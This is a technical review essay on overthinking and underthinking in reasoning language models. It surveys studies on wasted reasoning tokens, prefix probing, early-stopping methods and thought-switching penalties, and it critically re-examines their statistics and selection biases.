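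Fan and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models lack critical thinking is broader than their results support. OpenAI's o1 declined 55.7% of the incomplete GSM8K questions, more than any of the five conventional models they tested, and used 838 tokens on average. o3-mini, also from OpenAI, declined only 23.7%. The failure therefore seems to depend on how a model was trained, not on long reasoning itself.

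Their proposed cause is reinforcement learning that rewards format and accuracy without enough constraint on length. A simpler cause probably contributes too. If every training question has a known answer, replying that a question cannot be answered never earns the reward, while a guess occasionally might. A model can also learn the habit from another model's responses. After fine-tuning on just 50 of R1's responses to the undefined formulas, a conventional 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote longer answers to both complete and incomplete GSM8K questions and declined fewer of the incomplete ones.

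### Beyond mathematics

Chen and colleagues compared reasoning models with different, conventional ones, almost entirely on mathematics, apart from one set of graduate-level science questions. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, tested 14 open models on word problems, date arithmetic, logic puzzles and three kinds of recall task. The Qwen3 models they tested can answer with reasoning on or off, which gives a cleaner comparison because the model stays the same. On simple tasks, reasoning made responses five to twenty times as long. On simple reasoning tasks, it helped models below roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters but mostly not larger ones. On recall tasks, it made little difference to models of any size.

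The results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, show how the benefit changes with difficulty:

| Task | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Words, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV, grade 1 | 97.4% | 100.0% | 47 and 320 |
| ASDIV, grade 5 | 76.0% | 90.4% | 127 and 702 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 and 1,022 |
| Dates, level 1 | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 and 261 |
| Dates, level 3 | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 and 2,486 |
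| Dates, level 5 | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 and 3,336 |

Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues interpret this as a "narrow middle ground" where reasoning is worthwhile, between trivial tasks and tasks beyond the model's capacity, where it is wasted. The table supports the claim about trivial tasks but not the one about tasks beyond the model's capacity. On the hardest dates the model still gets more than half wrong, but reasoning multiplies its accuracy by five, and the 37-point gain is the largest in the table.

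They also examined the structure of traces from four large models. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to split each trace into segments that propose an answer and to label each segment by what it does to earlier ones, such as verifying, correcting or abandoning them. In traces with at least three different answers, three of the models tended to reach the correct answer late and then verify it repeatedly. The fourth, Qwen3-235B, found correct answers at any stage and kept exploring alternatives, sometimes dropping a right answer. One model is weak evidence that the second pattern is general, but the distinction is useful because the two patterns need different remedies.

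The researchers use this to give a new definition of overthinking, as continuing past the point where an extra stretch improves performance by less than a threshold ε. This is close to the value of computation, with ε as the minimum gain that justifies one more stretch. They set ε separately for each model after seeing its accuracy curve, at 0 for Qwen3-235B and 1 for Qwen3-32B, so their finding that both models should stop after the eighth stretch depends partly on that choice.

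### Is checking cheap insurance?

Checking every answer has some merit, since a check takes a few hundred tokens and a wrong answer may do real damage. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues call 80% of the extra reasoning on GSM8K wasted, presumably because the model already gets three quarters of the problems right with reasoning off. But nobody can tell the model in advance which quarter it will get wrong, so checking the other three quarters is not wasted.

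The defense is about checking done after a first answer, though, rather than the reasoning that leads to it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and used a language model to locate every candidate answer. Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of the located answers. More than 90% of the stretches of reasoning after the first answer left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, all the reasoning after the first answer took 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

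The gain from checking is modest, and nearly all of it seems to come from the first check. Chen and colleagues trained several versions of QwQ. The version that learned to stop at its first correct solution scored 91.0% on MATH500 with 1,016 tokens per problem. Keeping one check raised this to 92.8% with 1,331 tokens. The original model, with all its checks, scored 93.0% with 2,408. So the first check added nine correct answers out of 500 for about 315 more tokens per problem, and all the later checks together added one for about 1,080 more. A difference of one problem is noise, and even nine is not many, but these results give little reason to keep the later checks.

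Harder tasks justify more checking. When Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after it had verified an answer twice in a row, accuracy on the level 3 dates dropped from about 84% to 69%. Waiting for a third verification raised accuracy to 80%, with about 40% fewer words than the full trace. On ASDIV, stopping after two verifications would save tokens without hurting accuracy.

Kang and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, found that models check more on the easier sets, where the first answer is least likely to be wrong. This weakens the defense of rechecking as insurance against mistakes. The pattern is partly explained by the fewer tokens needed to recheck easy answers. Rechecking 2 + 3 takes about 30 tokens and rechecking a competition problem can take hundreds, so even a sensible reasoner might check easy answers more often if there were some chance of finding a mistake.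 On the simplest questions there is almost none. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes questions such as the length in centimeters of a one-meter rod, and keeps general questions only if a conventional model answered them correctly eight times out of eight. Qwen3-235B got 96.9% of the easy set right with reasoning off and 98.3% with reasoning on. With reasoning on, it used 1,632 reasoning tokens per question, or roughly 117,000 for each additional correct answer.

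Checks may be more useful in training data than during inference. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two conventional models on traces cut at either the first or the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Models trained on the longer traces scored 4.05 points higher on average, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. The researchers suggest that the longer traces show several ways to solve the same problem. A model might therefore learn from other models' checking without doing as much itself.

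### Newer models

By mid-2025, developers' models already varied widely in how much they reasoned on easy problems. On Aggarwal and colleagues' easy questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 154 reasoning tokens and o3 averaged 235, while most Qwen3 models used around 1,400 to 1,600 and Mistral's Magistral-Small used more than 3,300. Accuracy was similar for these models, between about 94% and 98%. Some developers have also moved part of the decision about how much to reason outside the trace. According to *Exstill* (2026), GPT-5 sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model depending on its complexity, and several providers let the user set the effort, which leaves whoever picks the setting to prevent overthinking on easy tasks.

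The best evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from *TuringSpace* (2026), which gave ten models interactive CAPTCHAs and compared how much they reasoned on the hardest and easiest quarters of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra reasoned 2.3 times as much on the hardest quarter as on the easiest. The ratio was 2.0 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1.8 for Claude Opus 5.5, but at most 1.07 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, which reasoned nearly as much on easy tasks as on hard ones. Astra, the strongest of the ten, averaged 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 averaged 24,015 and solved 32% of the tasks.

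These ratios measure how models divide their effort, but they don't separate checking from the reasoning that leads to a first answer. Spatial puzzles are also very different from school arithmetic. The waste was still large in open models from 2025, which outside researchers can examine in detail. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports that 64.3% of the reasoning tokens from six such models came after the point in the trace where accuracy peaked.

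## Reasoning past a correct answer

A model that solves 2 + 3 thirteen times wastes tokens but still answers 5. It is worse when a model reaches the right answer, keeps reasoning and ends with a wrong one. Chen et al. and Kang et al. looked for answers written in the trace, but a model may be able to answer correctly long before it writes an answer down. Two studies from 2026 instead stop the trace at many points and make the model answer at each one.

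### Cutting a trace and forcing an answer

This technique, prefix probing, has five steps:

1. The model answers a question normally, and the researchers save the whole trace.
2. They split the trace into short steps, usually at line breaks.
3. They keep only the first *k* steps (a prefix) and add a fixed text that ends the reasoning and opens a final answer.
4. The model completes the answer, and a program or a second model extracts it.
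5. The researchers compare it with the known answer, and repeat the process for every *k* from zero, meaning no reasoning at all, to the full trace.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning at successive points, add a sentence at each cut in which the model has "suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", and record the answer it then gives. Suppose the right answer is 24, and the answers at six successive cuts are 12, 18, 24, 24, 20 and 20. The model could have answered correctly at the third cut but finished with 20, which is harmful overthinking. If it had finished with 24, the reasoning after the third cut would have been verbose overthinking, which uses tokens without changing the result.

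The harmful overthinking rate *H* is the share of all questions on which some prefix of the trace gives the right answer but the full trace gives a wrong one. Caldarella and colleagues compare ordinary accuracy with oracle stopping, which ends each trace at its first correct prefix. Oracle stopping can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. It succeeds whenever any prefix is right, so its gain over ordinary accuracy is exactly *H*. The gain and the harm rate are therefore the same measurement, and neither is evidence for the other.

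### Right answers that did not last

The main experiments used five vision-language models and six benchmarks of questions about images. Oracle stopping raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average, more than the models had gained from their reasoning training. The largest gain was 23.3 points, for R1-VL on competition-style mathematics problems with figures. Many of the questions needed little reasoning. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, all five models came within 1.2 points of their normal accuracy when they answered immediately.

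Text-only models showed larger gaps. Oracle stopping raised Qwen3's score from 55.8% to 77.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and from 58.3% to 91.7% on AIME 2025. The AIME contest has only thirty questions, so a few traces can change its percentages a lot.

To find out what goes wrong, the researchers gave 4,842 harmful traces to a judge model, which compared the last correct prefix with the full trace. In most cases, it classified the error as misreading the image or faulty logic. Arithmetic mistakes were not the most common type for any model on any benchmark. In one trace, the model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, although its explanation had the herring increasing. The judge had to assign every trace one of three error types, even in ambiguous cases, and none covered an early answer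 that was right by luck.

Shorter traces might seem to leave less room for this sort of drift. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that ends a trace once the forced answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps:

| Rule | Accuracy | Average steps | Reported harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Stop after 5 unchanged steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Stop after 2 unchanged steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

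The rule cut trace length by at least half, but accuracy fell. It stops the model when successive answers agree, and a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one. It also ends some traces in which the model would later have corrected its answer.

The last column doesn't fit the accuracy figures, though. Accuracy plus the harmful rate should equal the share of questions with at least one correct prefix, which is 76.6% for full traces. Stopping early cannot create new correct prefixes, yet the two figures for the five-step rule add up to 82.7%. The rates in the table were probably not all computed from the same traces or with the same definition. The accuracy column still supports a weaker version of the claim. If 76.6% of questions had a correct prefix, the rules answered at least 12.3% and 13.4% of all questions wrongly even though a correct prefix existed, compared with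 10.1% for the full traces. Early stopping made these errors slightly more common, but probably not by the margin reported.

Training a model to reason less may slightly lower its harmful rate. The rate was 8.6% for DualMind-VLM, which learned to choose between answering quickly and reasoning, and 11.1% for VL-Rethinker, which learned to reason at length. DualMind-VLM wrote about half as many steps, with nearly equal accuracy. These are different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

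### Sixteen answers at every cut

A single forced answer shows whether the model happened to be right, but not how reliably it would be. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, therefore collect sixteen answers at each cut, and cut about every 256 tokens. If *L(k)* is the number of reasoning tokens up to cut *k* and *P(k)* is the share of the sixteen answers that are right, the reference point *k\** is the earliest cut where *P* reaches its maximum. With *n* as the end of the trace, the two measures are

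$$\text{OR} = 1 - \frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}, \qquad \text{AD} = P(k^*) - P(n)$$

The overthinking ratio (OR) is the share of tokens that come after the point of highest accuracy. Accuracy degradation (AD) is the accuracy lost between that point and the end. Suppose a trace of 10,000 tokens reaches its highest accuracy of 75% after 2,500 tokens and ends at 50%. Its OR is 75%, because 7,500 tokens come after the peak, and its AD is 25 points.

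The researchers applied this to gpt-oss-20b, two Qwen3 models and three models distilled from R1, with sixteen traces for each of 963 questions. The 64.3% of tokens mentioned earlier is the average overthinking ratio, and the average accuracy degradation was 9.03 points. The benchmarks differed widely:

| Benchmark | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with full reasoning | OR | AD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
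| MATH500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.83 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.88 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.42 |
| GPQA | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 16.98 |

On MATH500 the models wrote most of their tokens after the best stopping point and lost almost no accuracy, while on GPQA they wrote fewer such tokens and lost 17 points. Wasted tokens are therefore a poor guide to lost accuracy. Part of the contrast arises because a model that ends at 95% accuracy can't have lost more than 5 points. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, wasted tokens and lost accuracy had a weak negative correlation of −0.33.

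Guan and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed from one cut to the next. Early in the traces, accuracy rose more often than it fell. Later, most steps left it unchanged, and falls became more common than rises. Among the sixteen traces for a single question, two by the same model differed on average by 20 points in overthinking ratio and 10 points in accuracy degradation, so a stopping rule based only on the question would miss much of the variation.

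### Three ways to stop

Guan and colleagues used the same accuracy measurements to calculate the best possible choices for three kinds of stopping method, which gives an upper limit for each. Dynamic routing decides before the model starts whether to reason fully or not at all. A fixed budget sets a token cap for each question. Dynamic early exit monitors the trace and can stop at any point. Full reasoning scored 72.3% on the same probes.

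| Strategy | Share of full token budget needed to match full reasoning | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 71.4% | about 73% |
| Fixed budget | 35.0% | about 76% |
| Dynamic early exit | 14.2% | about 81% |

The ranking follows from the definitions, since a strategy with more options can always copy one with fewer, so the sizes of the gaps are more informative. Routing saves some tokens but barely raises accuracy, so most questions that these models get right benefit from some reasoning. The ceiling for early exit is the full-reasoning accuracy plus the 9 points of accuracy degradation, so any error in the degradation estimate carries over to the ceiling. The researchers also adapted one published method of each type, and all three fell below their ceilings.

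### How much of the loss is luck

Both studies use the correct answer to pick the best point in a reasoning trace, then compare that point with the end. This creates a selection bias, because if the forced answers vary at random, the best of many will look better than the last even when further reasoning does no harm.

Caldarella and colleagues' measure is the more exposed to this, because it accepts a single correct answer at any cut. Imagine a model that knows nothing and guesses among four options. With five independent prefixes, including the full trace, it is right at least once with probability

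$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76$$

The study's method would report a harmful rate of 51% for a model that guesses at random and is right 25% of the time. Real answers are far from independent because successive prefixes share most of their text, so the true inflation must be smaller. Hariri and colleagues found the same gap in parallel sampling, where at least one of eighty answers was right considerably more often than the majority vote was. A model may produce a right answer in one of many attempts without being able to identify it as right.

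Averaging sixteen answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at all thirty cuts of a trace. Each accuracy measured from sixteen answers has a standard deviation of 12.5 points, and the highest of thirty such measurements averages 75%. The method would record an accuracy degradation of about 25 points from noise alone. The best point would also fall, on average, no later than the middle of the trace, so the overthinking ratio would be at least about 50%.

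Most real traces aren't stuck at 50%, and noise is small where the model nearly always gives the same answer. Guan and colleagues supply what is needed to estimate the effect. In an appendix they recalculate both measures using fewer of the sixteen answers:

| Answers per cut | OR | AD (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.7% | 11.07 |
| 8 | 69.1% | 9.87 |
| 12 | 66.2% | 9.34 |
| 16 | 64.3% | 9.03 |

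Both measures fall as the number of answers rises, as selection bias predicts. Random error in an average of *m* answers shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*, and the four values for accuracy degradation lie almost exactly on the curve 7.0 + 8.2/√*m*. If the curve holds for larger *m*, unlimited answers would bring the loss down to about 7 points, so roughly 2 of the 9 points measured with sixteen answers would be noise. The overthinking ratio shows less sign of levelling off. It dropped 5.6 points from four answers to eight and another 4.8 from eight to sixteen. The paper acknowledges that sixteen answers may not identify the true best point. Its confidence interval for accuracy degradation, 8.4 to 9.7, does not include this uncertainty, because the resampling holds the sixteen answers fixed.

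Even with unlimited answers, a fall in accuracy need not mean that the model lost a correct solution. On a four-option question, a model that guesses evenly is right 25% of the time before it reasons. If it then settles on a wrong answer, its accuracy drops to zero and the method records a loss of 25 points. About 37% of the GPQA traces ended wrong, and if all of them had started from an even guess, this alone would account for 9 of the 17 points lost. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which are much harder to guess, and accuracy there fell by under 5 points although a third of the answers were wrong. Guessing doesn't explain the 12-point loss on LiveCodeBench, since a model can hardly guess a working program.

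If a model never answers correctly at any cut, its overthinking ratio is 100%, although there was no correct answer to reason past. This is because every point ties for best, and the earliest is the start of the trace.

### The replies to the guessing objection

Caldarella and colleagues argue that if random changes of answer caused harmful overthinking, it should be more common in multiple-choice questions, where a guess is more likely to be right. But among questions that the models solved at some point, the rate of harmful overthinking was 0.11 for multiple choice and 0.24 for free-form answers.

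This is a good argument against the simplest version of the objection, but it compares different questions. Free-form questions may be harder, or may produce longer traces with more chances to be right once. Qwen3's traces on AIME 2025 averaged 372 steps. If the model were forced to answer after each step, and each answer had an independent 1% chance of being right, at least one would be right 98% of the time. The two studies also disagree on text-only questions. Caldarella and colleagues found a higher harmful rate on AIME, which is free-form, than on GPQA, which is multiple-choice, while Guan and colleagues found a much larger loss on GPQA. Asking the same questions with and without answer options would separate the effect of format from that of difficulty.

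Caldarella and colleagues also repeated their analysis of VL-Rethinker on one benchmark with three random seeds, two wordings of the forced-answer text and two answer extractors. The ranking of questions by their first correct prefix stayed similar throughout. Pure luck wouldn't produce similar rankings across seeds, so the measure captures something stable about the questions. But a stable ranking could come mostly from easy questions that the model gets right with no reasoning, and we can't tell from it how many of the harmful cases began with a lucky guess.

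The same caution applies to their finding that correctness decays. After the first correct prefix, the probability of still being right dropped quickly and levelled off at about 0.2 after roughly 100 further steps. If some first correct answers are lucky guesses, an early drop is expected, because a lucky guess at one cut doesn't make the answer at the next cut more likely to be right. The later part of the curve comes only from unusually long traces, which are more likely to be ones where the model was struggling.

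A cleaner measurement would use separate answers to choose the best cut and to judge it. Guan and colleagues could choose the cut with eight of their sixteen answers and measure accuracy there with the other eight, without generating anything new. Caldarella and colleagues could count how often traces pass through a particular wrong option before ending on another answer, and compare that with the rate for the right option. Some of the harm is surely real, as the krill example suggests, but the published figures are better read as upper limits.

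### Editing the traces used in training

The right answer is known during training, so a training method can legitimately use hindsight. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this hindsight to change what the model learns from a correct attempt. The usual training, as with R1-Zero, gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so any checking after the answer gets as much credit as the reasoning that found it.

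When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model was trained with rewards for correctness and format only, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose, and words associated with checking became more common both before and after the first correct answer. Among attempts at the same question, the correct ones repeated their final answer more often than the wrong ones. If successful attempts contain more repetition, rewarding success also rewards repetition and can make it more common. The comparison is only suggestive, because a model is more likely to restate an answer once it has found a solution.

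The remedy, dynamic rollout editing, makes at most one edit to each trace in which the correct answer appears:

1. A program finds the first sentence after which it can extract the correct answer.
2. Starting there, the method adds the words "Final Answer" after each sentence until the model closes its reasoning with the same correct answer.
3. It deletes the rest of the original reasoning, and the model writes a new final response.
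4. If that response is also correct, the edited trace joins the original in the training group.

A verified edit scores 1, a correct unedited trace 0 and a wrong one −1. This rewards the model for stopping even on easy questions where every attempt is right, because the edited versions rank above the originals. The method also excludes the shared opening from the calculation for the original trace, so that the trace's lower score doesn't discourage the reasoning that found the answer.

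Wei and colleagues trained three reasoning models this way on mathematics problems and tested them on AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. The models used 22% to 28% fewer reasoning tokens, and most of the tokens cut were ones that had come after the first correct answer. Adding a length penalty to ordinary training cut tokens by only 2% to 6%. Average accuracy rose by 0.4 and 0.2 points for two models and fell by 1.0 point for the largest.

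These accuracy figures help indicate how much of the oracle gain is achievable. Two of the three models also appear in Guan and colleagues' study, which put their accuracy degradation at 9.1 and 5.6 points. Removing a quarter of their tokens, mainly from the part after the first correct answer, changed accuracy by +0.4 and −1.0 points. If much of the measured loss came from models abandoning correct solutions, accuracy should have improved more. The test is incomplete, because the edited models still wrote more than 10,000 tokens per question and had to judge for themselves when to stop. But the result fits the view that stopping earlier saves compute more reliably than it improves accuracy.

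### Longer traces for the same question

Prefix probing compares points within one trace, but comparing whole traces also shows accuracy rising and then falling with length. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models and ranked them by length. In three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, the shortest or second-shortest answers were the most accurate. In the other, the fourth-shortest were. For more than 60% of the questions, the shortest answer was correct.

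The researchers capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, and a response cut off at the cap would usually count as both long and wrong. On the MATH benchmark, wrong responses averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many probably hit the cap. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) leaves out unfinished traces and still finds that shorter traces are more often correct. Choosing the shortest trace for each question beat a random choice by 2.2 to 15.7 points on mathematics benchmarks, and choosing the longest lost 5.4 to 18.8 points across all benchmarks.

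Su and colleagues conjecture that extra reasoning after a short correct answer adds errors. It is at least as likely that errors cause the extra reasoning. A model that makes a mistake early may run into contradictions and write a long trace trying to resolve them. Both explanations support picking the shortest of several finished answers, but only the first predicts that cutting a long trace short would help.

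In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced three models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, to keep reasoning by adding "Wait" each time a model tried to finish, as Muennighoff and colleagues had. In one setting, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024. This shows that forced continuation can lower accuracy. However, a model rarely has its ending replaced by "Wait" a dozen times during training, so the decline may reflect confusion caused by the intervention. Small models may also tolerate it worse than large ones.

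### Why accuracy might rise and then fall

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that extra thinking makes a model's answers more varied without making its reasoning better. They represent the answers as points on a line, normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_\pi$, and the reward as a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_r$ around the right answer. Let *D* be the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and let $s^2 = \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_\pi^2$ be the total variance. The expected reward is then

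$$\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-D^2/2s^2}$$

If the typical answer is far from the right one, more variety helps at first because some answers land near the target, but too much variety spreads the answers so widely that few land there. The expected reward peaks where the total variance $s^2$ equals $D^2$. For a distance of 3 and $\sigma_r = 1$, the expected reward is 0.010 when $\sigma_\pi$ is 0.5, rises to 0.081 when it is 2.8, and falls to 0.038 when it is 10. If the typical answer is close to the right one, more variety only lowers the reward. Under this account, extra thinking should therefore help on questions that a model usually gets wrong and hurt on those it usually gets right.

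The researchers found that their smallest model's answers became more varied as they added "Wait", slowly at first and then steeply. But a near miss earns no credit on a mathematics problem, and more varied guesses seldom hit the one correct number, so variety alone is unlikely to explain the initial rise in accuracy. It explains the later fall more convincingly, and the results of the researchers' alternative method fit that explanation. Splitting a budget of 16,000 tokens among independent traces and taking a majority vote gave up to 22% higher accuracy than one long trace, since a vote filters out scattered errors.

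Another explanation is that a trace has many steps and each one can fail. *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this process. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), the simplest version of that model sets the error rate of each step at *T/(NM)*, where *T* is the difficulty of the task, *N* the number of steps and *M* the capability of the language model. Splitting a task into more steps makes each step easier, but even an easy step carries some risk of error, and those risks accumulate.

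Invented numbers illustrate the resulting curve. Suppose *T/M* is 0.5, each step has a 0.5% chance of a slip, and any error ruins the answer. A one-step solution then succeeds 50% of the time, five steps 58%, twenty steps 55% and a hundred steps 37%. Doubling the model's capability lowers the best number of steps from five to three. The error-accumulation account predicts that stronger models need shorter traces for the same task, that harder tasks justify longer ones, and that accuracy keeps falling as a trace grows past its best length. In the earlier example, where checks both repair and spoil answers, accuracy levels off because repairs continue. Traces in which the model can find and correct its mistakes should behave more like that example, so the error-accumulation account fits best where mistakes are hard to notice.

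Guo and colleagues propose that the risk of an error at each step grows as the trace gets longer. Their tasks require a model to keep track of an exact state, for instance the order of sixteen items after a series of swaps. They argue that in a longer trace the model's attention spreads over more text and retrieves the current state less reliably. For GPT-4o they fit an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. On this fit, the chance of an error-free solution is 50% at 22 steps and 5% at 60. With a constant 2% error rate, it would be 64% and 30%. Across the twelve models tested, accuracy crossed 50% at depths between 19 and 31, and this depth was greater for the larger open models than for the smaller ones.

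If this account is right, better training or prompting should barely raise that limit, while a tool that tracks the state should remove it. On the harder puzzles, the models scored 17% to 42% alone and 76% to 94% with a solver. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 shortest solutions added 0.9 points, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence of a limit in the architecture, though a result from one small model is weak evidence for that. They estimate that the measured spreading of attention explains only about 11% of the growth in error.

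Their results are also weaker evidence of overthinking than the paper claims. "Depth" here is the smallest number of moves that solves a puzzle, so the falling curve compares easy puzzles with hard ones, not short reasoning with long reasoning on the same puzzle. When the researchers encouraged the models to reason for longer, accuracy rose by about one point, which is too small a change to matter but is the opposite of what we would expect if extended reasoning caused the failure.

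These explanations treat extra tokens as further chances to make a mistake. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović and Patel (2025) also report a "sweet spot" beyond which more reasoning can lower performance, but they find that R1 keeps returning to problem framings it has already explored, which makes it harder for the model to explore new ones. On this account, the later part of a trace adds little because it repeats the earlier part, and extra tokens should help when the model uses them to try a new approach.

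## Leaving a promising line too early

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) introduced the term underthinking for a model's habit of leaving an approach before working on it long enough to find out whether it works. In the paper's main example, QwQ-32B-Preview is given two equations in *x* and *y*. It makes a sound start, recognizing within the first 411 tokens that they resemble the equations of ellipses centered at (0, 0) and (20, 11). It then keeps changing approach, going through 25 lines of reasoning in all, and after about 7,270 more tokens it guesses an answer that its reasoning does not support.

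### Finding the lines that would have worked

To look for such cases automatically, Wang and colleagues first split each trace into separate lines of reasoning, which they call thoughts. They read QwQ's responses and collected expressions that mark a change of approach, such as "alternatively". Llama-3.3-70B then searched every response for these expressions and judged whether each one signaled a real change or was only stylistic.

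Two models distilled from R1 judged each thought. Each model saw the problem, the thought and the correct answer. It had to check the thought, follow it to the end if it could lead to the answer, and rate its confidence out of 2. A thought counted as correct if either model gave a rating of 2.

This standard is loose because a "correct" thought can be far from the answer, and the judge is a different model that can see the answer. An accurate restatement of the problem might pass, because a strong model can solve the problem from there. The rule for when to switch depends on the model's own chance of finishing a line and the tokens it would need, and the judges estimate neither.

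### The underthinking score

The score measures how much of a wrong response comes after the first correct thought:

$$\text{underthinking score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \frac{L_i - F_i}{L_i}$$

*N* is the number of wrong responses, $L_i$ is the length of response *i* in tokens, and $F_i$ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If a response has no correct thought, $F_i$ equals $L_i$ and the response scores zero, because the model never found a workable approach to abandon. The ellipse example has 7,681 tokens, so its score is (7,681 − 411)/7,681, or 0.946.

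QwQ's average underthinking score was 65.0% on AIME 2024, 58.2% on the hardest level of MATH500 and 48.3% on GPQA. R1, the stronger model, scored higher than QwQ on MATH500 (65.4%) and GPQA (58.8%) but much lower on AIME (37.0%). Wang and colleagues suggest that R1's training suits AIME problems better. But R1's AIME score is an average of only eight responses, because it got the other 22 problems right.

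In the same study, wrong responses used 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more switches between thoughts. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, and in more than half of them over 10% of the thoughts were correct.

### How much the judges' mistakes could produce

To check the judges, the researchers gave them the last thought of QwQ's response to each of 90 AIME problems, where the final answer shows whether the thought was right. The judges accepted 29 of the 35 correct thoughts (82.9%) and rejected 45 of the 55 wrong ones (81.8%).

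An 18% error rate is tolerable for a single thought, but a wrong response contains many thoughts, and one mistaken pass is enough to count it among the 70%. If the judges' errors were independent, ten wrong thoughts would produce at least one false "correct" with probability

$$1 - 0.818^{10} \approx 0.87$$

Judges who pass 18% of wrong thoughts would mark at least one thought correct in 70% of responses made up of six wrong thoughts. They would also mark more than 10% of thoughts correct in a typical response with no correct thoughts, so the finding that over 10% of thoughts were correct has the same problem.

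This error also affects the underthinking score. Suppose a response has ten equally long thoughts, all wrong, and the judges independently pass each one with probability 0.182. They read an average of (1 − 0.818¹⁰)/0.182, or 4.8 thoughts, before they pass one or run out. The expected score is then 1 − 4.8/10, or 52%. For a response with 25 wrong thoughts, it is 78%. The paper reports scores from 37% to 76%.

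Real errors are not independent. If one misconception runs through a whole trace, the judges may reject every thought built on it, which would make the chance of a false pass lower than 87%. The judges also missed 17% of the sound thoughts, which lowers the score. But they were tested on final thoughts, which tend to include an answer that they can compare with the correct one, and unfinished early thoughts are harder to judge. Some wrong responses surely contain a workable idea, as the ellipse example does, but the 70% figure is weak evidence of how many.

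### Hard problems and frequent switches

The comparison of right and wrong responses has a different weakness, which is that wrong responses come mostly from hard problems, where even a sensible reasoner would change approach more often. In the paper's data, models wrote more thoughts and tokens as MATH500 problems rose from level 1 to level 5. The researchers limited their later MATH500 analysis to level 5, but problems within that level, and within AIME, still differ in difficulty.

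As with trace length, failure may cause the switching rather than the reverse. Wang and colleagues write that wrong responses are longer "due to" more frequent switching, but a comparison between different problems cannot establish this. They show that conventional models' right and wrong responses were about equally long, so longer wrong responses are characteristic of reasoning models. This does not show whether fewer switches would have produced more right answers.

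### Making a switch less likely

The researchers tested that question by intervening while the model writes. At each position a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The thought switching penalty, or TIP, subtracts an amount α from the scores of tokens such as "alternatively" during the first β tokens of each thought:

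$$\hat{z}_{t,v} = \begin{cases} z_{t,v} - \alpha & \text{if } v \in \hat{V} \text{ and } t < \Psi + \beta \\ z_{t,v} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_{t,v}$ is the score of token *v* at position *t*, $\hat{V}$ is the set of switching tokens, and Ψ is the position where the current thought began. Wang and colleagues chose α = 3 and β = 600 by trying various settings on AIME problems from 2022 and 2023. Subtracting 3 from a token's score divides its weight by about 20, so a switching word's chance of coming next would fall from 30% to about 2%.

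| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Switching tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, MATH500 level 5 | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 to 5.7 |
| QwQ, GPQA | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 to 7.3 |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 to 13.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 to 4.5 |
| R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 to 5.7 |

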